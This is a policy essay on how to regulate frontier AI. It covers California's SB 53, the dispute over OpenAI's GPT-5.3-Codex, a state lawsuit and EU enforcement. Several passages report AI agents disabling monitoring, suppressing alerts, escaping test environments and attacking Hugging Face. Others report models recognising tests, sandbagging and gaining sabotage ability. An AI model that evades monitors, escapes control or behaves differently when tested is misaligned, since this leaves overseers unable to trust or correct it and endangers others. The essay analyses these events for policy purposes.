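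Sometimes a company can lift a restriction without amending its framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches the Critical level of hacking ability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing the missing standard. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an upcoming model, and that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards to suit a deployment of such abilities. An outsider could reasonably ask whether the duty to halt had applied, but under the framework, OpenAI decides when it has specified enough.

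### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of the duty to comply came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, the company treated the model as High for hacking ability.

If a model is rated High for hacking, OpenAI's framework requires the company to protect it against theft and guard against misuse by customers. Before using the model on a large scale internally, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, which means the model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. A model that is good at hacking would be better at this.

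*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only when a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause one of the severe harms it covers.

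In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Four parts of the framework are relevant to the dispute.

| What the framework provides | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|
| The safeguards for High hacking ability include protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
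| The description of the risk, beside that list, refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| The entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category | The Midas Project's, although the framework lists this as a "potential response" |
| In such a report, OpenAI may argue that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously | Partly OpenAI's, because low autonomy can justify lighter safeguards |

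The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. OpenAI can fairly argue that safeguards should match the risk they address, and the framework connects this risk to autonomy. But under the framework, OpenAI is meant to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in a report on its safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI still had to write the report. The model was also High in biology, which would have called for the same report even without the hacking rating.

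OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a report of that kind. The monitoring checked the model's activity afterwards, so it could reveal bad behaviour but not stop it.

Other readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, summarised the framework as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. So a careful reader with no stake in this release had tentatively reached the same interpretation as the Midas Project.

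Even if OpenAI's reading is right, somebody had to find out whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular gave the model a set of challenges that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and it solved none of them.

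Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly but was much better at sabotage than earlier models. Apollo cautioned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI was making that kind of argument about autonomy. However, Apollo's sabotage tests were short, and Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage, so the tests did not directly measure long-range autonomy.

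OpenAI also handled uncertainty about hacking and autonomy differently. It assumed the model was dangerous at hacking because it could not rule this out, but assumed it was safe on autonomy because it had no evidence of danger. OpenAI admitted that it lacked a good way to look for such evidence. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently.

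OpenAI set the standard in its own framework, interpreted it when the wording proved unclear, and chose the tests it used to measure autonomy. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient and OpenAI's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. Outside organisations tested the model's hacking ability, its capacity for sabotage and some of its safeguards, but none decided whether OpenAI had complied with its framework.

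The Attorney General could have challenged the outcome. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It seems to have taken no public action over the release, so OpenAI's interpretation has stood.

A court could have settled part of the dispute without much help from AI experts, because judges interpret unclear documents all the time. In contract cases, they often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A safety framework is not a contract, but a similar approach would discourage companies from benefiting from their own unclear drafting. Judging whether the model had long-range autonomy would have been much harder, because the main evidence came from the company, which had no robust test.

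SB 53 also has no procedure for resolving such a dispute before a release. A company unsure of what its framework requires can amend it first, as Calvin and the Midas Project thought OpenAI should have done. OpenAI was again the first to decide whether its note in the system card materially changed the framework or only clarified it. SB 53 required the company to publish the new version and justify it within 30 days only if the change was material.

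### California's suit against OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California's Department of Justice opened a formal investigation, and on 30 September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The attorney general's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

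The suit relies on two older bodies of law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law lets officials act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, such as a factory polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments put everyone who relies on internet-connected computers at risk.

In the state's first major case over the safety of a frontier model, the California Attorney General cites those two laws on the front page of the complaint but not SB 53, and his opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53 either. The state could still rely on a breach of SB 53 within an unfair-competition claim, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice is "unlawful". SB 53 also expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

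The choice is striking because Bonta alleges something close to an SB 53 violation. He claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If any of those policies was part of OpenAI's framework, violating it would also violate SB 53. To prove an SB 53 violation, the state would have to find a sufficiently definite promise in the framework and show that OpenAI broke it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests how OpenAI might respond.

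Bonta's suit also draws on OpenAI's published safety statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack.

A court can judge such a claim without much builder expertise, by comparing a public promise of constant oversight with records showing who was watching and when. The statement also doesn't have to concern a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as it might under SB 53's ban on false statements. A company's reassuring blog posts can therefore have legal consequences even when its framework is too vague to enforce.

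The state also uses OpenAI's more candid publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

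Private groups have tried something similar. In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not have sued under SB 53's penalty clause, which only the Attorney General can use. The groups quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of the future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm. Developers therefore risk claims of deception if they reassure the public, or of knowing recklessness if they warn it. That could encourage them to be accurate, but lawyers may instead advise them to publish as little as the law allows.

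OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI company had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office.

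Bonta describes that cooperation differently, alleging that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents. If these unproven allegations are true, even an attorney general with formal investigative powers has had trouble getting the evidence needed to assess a developer's conduct.

A court may need to know more to write the remedy than to decide the deception claim. According to Xinhua, the state wants binding orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. The court could easily write an order to stop making misleading statements. To order safe model testing, it would have to define adequate isolation and monitoring, or direct OpenAI to write a plan and have somebody review it. The court would then face the problem the legislature avoided in SB 53.

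The Attorney General's office is trying to acquire some of this expertise. Bonta said it was "beefing up" its in-house knowledge through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Lawyers with technical advisers may be able to tell when a developer has broken a promise, but it is harder to predict which testing arrangements will contain the next model, and OpenAI's own staff apparently got this wrong.

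### What a violation costs

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $128,000 a minute. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore about eight minutes of the company's revenue.

Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than the fine. Anthropic took in roughly $1.3 billion a week in that quarter. If a new model accounted for only 1% of this, a week's delay to finish a promised safety test would cost about $13 million in revenue, though not all of that would be profit. A company interested only in money would release the model on time and pay the penalty, even if it was certain to be caught. In practice it is far from certain to be caught, because the state relies largely on journalists, watchdogs and employees to notice violations.

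The total could be higher if a court counted many violations, and SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation of a framework. A company that skips a monthly check for a year might have committed one violation or 12. It might also have published several false statements about its compliance, each with its own penalty.

Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law depend heavily on how courts count violations, and courts may count each misleading communication separately. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, far below SB 53's cap. With two defendants, the state would need to prove 200 violations to reach $1 million. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation, under the unfair-competition and false-advertising laws.

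The state can also seek restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. So an older, general consumer law may be a greater threat to a frontier developer than the law written specifically for it, at least where the company has misled the public.

The European Union's AI Act ties the maximum fine to a company's size. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $17 billion a quarter, 3% of a year's turnover is about $2 billion, or about 2,000 times California's cap for a single violation. An authority still has to prove the violation, so a large fine for breaching a vague duty may deter less than it appears to.

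Companies have other reasons to comply. A finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could lead customers or staff to leave, and would help plaintiffs in other lawsuits. The state may also have leverage over a particular company. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had won concessions from OpenAI during its restructuring, including that the company would prioritise safety. He had that leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, so he would not have it over most other developers.

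These pressures probably work best on flagrant violations. The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation attracted press coverage, but it depended on a three-word phrase in a table and an ability that nobody could measure well. Customers were unlikely to follow the argument or change suppliers over it.

### Evidence from older planning rules

Other industries offer some evidence on whether planning rules reduce harm. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) studied 14 American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. She compared the change in reported releases at those factories with that at similar factories in other states. This controls for national trends, such as new technology or stricter federal rules.

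Factories subject to the planning laws reduced their releases by about 30% more than other factories. The difference lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded. The effect is substantial, especially since some of these states, including Massachusetts, did not require factories to carry out their plans. Managers who had to list their uses of toxic chemicals may have found savings they had overlooked. Once they had made the easy changes, another round of planning would have achieved less.

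The study's main weakness is that factories reported their own releases to the federal toxics inventory, sometimes inaccurately. A law that improved managers' reporting could therefore appear to have reduced pollution. The states that adopted planning laws may also have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not capture.

California's workplace safety rules show how much depends on enforcement. Since 1991, the state has required employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012) found that when inspectors cited employers under this rule, it was usually only for lacking an adequate written programme. In a small share of inspections, they cited employers for failing to train workers, look for hazards or investigate accidents. Injury rates at those workplaces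 then fell by more than 20% over two years. The researchers found little sign that checking the document alone helped.

Oil companies' plans for responding to spills in the Gulf of Mexico are a well-known example of paper compliance. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. The national commission that investigated the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that BP's response plan listed walruses among the animals at risk, although none live in the Gulf, and named a wildlife expert who had died years before. BP also claimed in the plan that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. The well released roughly 60,000 barrels a day at its worst, but the response could not keep up.

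The federal regulator had approved the plan. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had almost identical plans, and three of the four also mentioned walruses. The regulator didn't need drilling expertise to notice that walruses don't belong in a plan for the Gulf, so its failure was partly inattention. Testing the claim about recovery capacity, however, would have required engineers, ships and a realistic exercise.

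Factories had advantages over frontier developers. They released chemicals every year, so managers and regulators could see whether the amounts were falling, and cutting waste often saved money. But a spill plan might sit unused for decades before an emergency showed that it did not work. Frontier AI frameworks are more like spill plans where they cover catastrophes that have never happened, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the safeguards would prevent one.

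Developers use other parts of their frameworks regularly, when they test each new model, monitor their agents every day and decide who may access their model weights. The state could check whether they did these things as promised, much as California's more thorough inspectors asked whether employers had actually trained their workers. SB 53 makes many of those promises enforceable but does not provide for such inspections.

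## Rules that fix the outcome and leave the method open

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. An outcome rule would close that gap by requiring the developer to reach a stated result, such as a model with no unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties, by whatever method it chose. A legislature needs little builder expertise to write such a rule, but someone must later do the harder work of judging whether a model that has not yet hurt anyone is safe enough.

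Lawmakers can leave that question to a court, set a numerical limit on risk, or make the developer argue in advance that its model is safe.

### A duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have imposed a duty of care on AI developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that year. Developers would have had to take reasonable care not to produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The bill set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

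Courts apply the same test in ordinary negligence cases, where they ask whether a defendant took the precautions a sensible person in its position would have taken. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. A $10 million safeguard that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000 saves $100 million on average, so leaving it out is unreasonable. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in a million, it saves $1 million on average, and the developer may skip it. For most AI safeguards, nobody knows which of those probabilities is closer to the truth.

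SB 1047 gave courts four factors to consider instead of a probability: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk. None was conclusive. The comparison with competitors is the easiest for a court to make, but it makes the industry's own practice the standard.

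A court does not have to treat common industry practice as the standard of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time. A court could similarly find that every frontier developer was careless. It would need a witness to describe a better safeguard that developers could have used, and for frontier models that witness would probably have builder expertise.

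SB 1047 would have made some of this evidence easier to get. Developers would have had to write their protocols objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether they had followed them, which might have prevented the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. They would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

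The main drawback of a duty of care is that developers learn what it requires only when a court decides a case. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle this uncertainty, and large companies with many lawyers probably can. Drivers and doctors know roughly what reasonable care means because courts have decided thousands of cases about crashes and botched operations. But if catastrophes are rare, a duty that covers only catastrophes would produce almost no cases, so its meaning would stay vague.

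### A limit expressed as a number

Aviation and nuclear regulators state some of their goals as probabilities. Under American and European guidance, a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems is acceptable only if it is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

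A legislature could decide that the public will tolerate, for each frontier AI system, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills more than 50 people. Setting that limit takes no knowledge of how to build the system, but showing that a system meets it does.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Establishing a lower failure rate takes proportionally more trials.

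| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 requests | 300 requests | A quick automated test |
| 1 in 10,000 requests | 30,000 requests | A larger automated test |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 30,000 system-years | Ten AI systems running for 3,000 years |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, for 1,000 years |

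A single failure raises the requirement in the third row to about 47,000 system-years. In seven decades, the nuclear industry has accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and at least five power reactors have melted down. The operating record therefore cannot show that reactors meet the American benchmark, though modern designs may well meet it.

The calculation is too generous for AI because the trials are not independent. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a trick that defeats the safeguards on one copy will usually defeat them on all. A million copies running for a year therefore do not provide a million system-years of evidence about a shared flaw. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a good record for the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one.

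Aircraft and reactor engineers make up for the shortage of evidence by calculating the risk from the parts. If a plane loses control only when two separate computers fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability of losing control in any given hour is one in 10 billion. This method works when engineers have tested the parts many times and know that the failures are unrelated. Nobody can divide a frontier model into parts with known failure rates, because even its developers, as Toner noted, have no good way to work out what each number inside it does.

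In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA showed that even for ordinary software, testing could not establish the very low failure rates that aviation demands. Aviation regulators generally do not ask for a failure probability for software, and instead require a more rigorous development process when its failure would be more dangerous. Although aviation is the industry best known for its numerical limit, its approach to software, the component that most resembles AI, is close to a management-based rule.

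The manufacturer's assumptions can also determine whether a design appears to meet the limit. When Boeing assessed the flight-control software of its 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. The crews could not recover, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, whose engineers knew the plane best.

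*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to directly determine whether a developer may release a model. It recommends that developers use a tolerable level of risk to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on whether a model has crossed them. This is sensible, but someone with builder expertise has to convert the public limit on risk into a technical threshold.

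### A safety case for the regulator

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and the regulator has to accept it before the platform can operate.

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the independent experts who led the drafting, set out how to do this in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

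Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, it goes through the following steps:

1. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
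3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
4. It compares the result with its criteria, leaving a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people may get around.
5. It proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or keeps it off the market.

Before releasing a model, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the developer's conclusion in detail and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can look at the evidence behind a score.

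The Code is considerably more demanding than SB 53, which does not require measurable thresholds, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code sets no maximum number of deaths or probability of disaster, and the developer may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate".

The drafters did set a minimum level for security. A developer chooses which attackers its defences must stop, but these must include a group with no existing access to the company and roughly the capability of ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This sets how strong a test attack on model weights should be, at least for attacks by criminals and other private groups. It also shows that outsiders can write a fairly exact outcome standard where they can borrow knowledge from an established field such as cybersecurity.

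### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can question a weak threshold even if the developer applied it faithfully, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. No California official has a comparable power under SB 53. However, a product can go into use without the AI Office first accepting a safety case, whereas the British offshore regulator must accept one beforehand.

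Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and impose fines. According to the European Commission, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it prefers to start with a technical discussion with the company.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can evaluate AI models. Officials can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model weights. They can also make the developer switch off logging of the officials' activity, since a company that saw the test questions could prepare its next model for them. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help, and must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. In an urgent case, it can temporarily keep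 a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation, before opening formal proceedings.

These powers could give the AI Office much of the evidence that California's Attorney General has struggled to obtain, but using them requires staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Officials who do not know how to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities will learn little from access to its weights, and 36 people cannot examine every frontier model as thoroughly as the company that built it.

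The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv reported that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

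By October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. It adds that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents. Even when everyone agrees on the facts, lawyers can therefore dispute which outcomes an outcome rule covers.

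### Tests that stand in for the outcome

Regulators and developers rely on proxy tests because they can't wait for 30,000 system-years or let a model help with a real biological attack. A test of biological risk might measure how many laboratory questions a model answers correctly. To draw a conclusion about safety from that score, someone has to judge how much the answers would help a real attacker and how likely that attacker is to succeed at the other parts of an attack.

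Under the Code, a testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, which members might show with a doctorate, three years of relevant work or a widely used test they designed. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests.

Proxy tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had done so well on most of its automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer show that it was below the next capability threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. Those employees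 probably knew more about the question than anyone outside the company, but a regulator could not repeat the survey without hiring people like them.

A more basic problem is that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. According to the system card, Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment.

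Whether a model recognises a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic examined this in 2025 by suppressing patterns inside an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that were associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour increased moderately in some of the experiments. Altering a model's internal workings may have other effects, but the finding suggests that a model can behave well in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

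The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble the situations of interest. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, 30,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound on its failure rate in tests but are much weaker evidence about its failure rate in use.

The Code requires developers to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, including "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Developers can build more realistic tests, look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, or monitor what it does in ordinary use. All three methods require expertise and close access to the model, and tests may need to change as newer models get better at recognising them.

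### Leaky buildings and diesel cars

Regulators in other fields have also had to judge an outcome before they could observe it, sometimes with expensive results. In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code. The code required walls and roofs to keep out water that could cause damage, but let builders choose the materials and design. Many built fashionable houses with smooth cladding, little or no roof overhang and no gap behind the cladding for moisture to drain or dry. A later change in standards allowed them to use untreated timber frames, which rotted when water got in and could not escape.

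Peter May studied New Zealand's leaky-homes crisis in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) and concluded that the regulatory system had given builders flexibility without enough accountability. Local councils and private certifiers approved designs without good evidence that they would stay dry, and the damage often appeared years after an inspector had passed the house. A 2009 estimate for the government put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

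The performance code was one cause, along with weak inspection and the change in timber standards. But the case suggests that people who build something do not always know how to make it safe, since many of the builders seem not to have realised that the new walls would rot. Frontier developers are also using new designs whose faults may take time to appear, and an inspector who looks only at the finished product may miss the same faults that the developers miss.

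Volkswagen's engineers knowingly evaded the American limit on nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars. Regulators measured emissions by running cars through a standard laboratory test, and Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The car ran its pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

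*The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) argues that this was more than one company's fraud. A performance standard depends on a test, which gives companies a reason to do well on the test without reducing the harm. In 1998, American regulators settled a case with makers of truck engines that met the limits in tests but switched to a more polluting, fuel-saving mode on the highway. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) warns that AI companies might likewise find ways to score well without doing as much about the real problem.

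With AI, a similar failure could happen without a dishonest engineer. Volkswagen had to write software to detect the test, but a model can learn during training to recognise tests, even if nobody intended it to. Investigators exposed Volkswagen after researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment on cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The road tests worked because instruments can measure nitrogen oxide, which is the same substance in a laboratory and on a highway, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for a model's willingness to deceive its users.

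### Outcomes that were easy to measure

Outcome rules have worked well where regulators could measure the result directly. In 1990, the United States set a declining limit on total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let companies trade emission permits. Plants had to measure the gas in their chimneys continuously. Companies chose their own methods, and many switched to low-sulphur coal instead of installing expensive filters. Schmalensee and Stavins (2013) report in *The SO₂ Allowance Trading System* that emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though electricity generation from coal rose by 25%.

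The government did not need to know which method was cheapest for each plant, so this rule did replace builder expertise. But a power plant emits sulphur dioxide every hour, the monitor measures the pollutant itself, and a company that exceeds its allowance has done only limited, partly reversible harm by the time officials notice.

A proxy test can also work if it closely resembles the danger. American rules for child-resistant packaging, which date from the 1970s, do not require any particular cap. Testers give the package to a panel of children, mostly aged around four, and see whether they can open it. At least 85% must fail in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must still fail after an adult has shown them how. Rodgers (1996), in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*, estimated that the packaging reduced young children's deaths from swallowing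 these medicines by about 45%.

Some of the evidence is unfavourable. Viscusi's *The Lulling Effect* (1984) found no clear benefit from child-resistant caps on aspirin and suggested that some parents had become less careful or left the awkward caps off. Still, regulators could design a good test because the children on the panel closely resembled the children at risk and had no reason to pretend they could not open the bottle.

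Some AI outcomes resemble these cases more than catastrophic risk does. A regulator could test how often a chatbot gives crisis-line information to a user who mentions suicide, or how often a medical assistant misses a dangerous drug interaction. The test cases would resemble real ones, failures would be common enough to measure, and doctors could mark the answers without having trained a model. Coglianese and Crum think performance standards suit AI mainly in such narrow uses. As an example of where the standards don't work well, they describe a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and then lets it answer questions about life-threatening allergies. Meeting the standard for taking orders is little evidence that the model can safely answer allergy questions, and a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses.

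### Paying for the harm afterwards

A legislature can make developers pay for harm after their models cause it. It then does not have to design a test for the harm, and, as Coglianese and Crum note, the regulator does not have to know beforehand whether damage will come from bad data, the model's design or a later modification. The developer has to consider all of these because it will pay for the damage. This approach is attractive for harms that are fairly common and that developers can afford to pay for, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's records, because it uses builder expertise without requiring the regulator to acquire it.

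Applying these rules in court still takes expertise. A victim has to show that the model caused the harm and, under a duty of reasonable care, that the developer should have prevented it. The company that trained the model may share responsibility with another that adapted it and the person who used it. Under strict liability, a developer pays even if it was careful, so nobody has to prove that it was careless. But somebody must still establish what the model did, often from records that the developer holds.

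Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Compensation cannot help people who have died, and the damages could exceed the developer's assets and insurance combined. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million. At that value, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost $1.3 trillion in lives alone, about 19 years of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, one ten times worse would not cost the developer any more, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

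Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the developer took. The company would then pay for some of its catastrophic risk while it still had money. The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of case he has in mind, because the direct damage was modest but the behaviour was alarming. To choose the amount, a court would have to estimate how likely such an incident was to end in disaster, and experts disagree widely about that.

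Weil also supports requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The United States already requires this of nuclear reactor operators, who must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. But Congress capped their total liability, now at roughly $16 billion, because insurers would not cover the full risk. An insurer covering a frontier developer would want to assess its safeguards before setting a price, and would have to find people able to do so.

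## Prescriptive technical rules and the knowledge they need

Outcome rules and liability leave developers to work out how to make a model safe, and someone else judges afterwards whether they succeeded. A prescriptive rule specifies the safety measure itself, so the people writing it have to do most of the difficult thinking before it takes effect. If they misunderstand the technology, every developer has to follow the mistaken rule.

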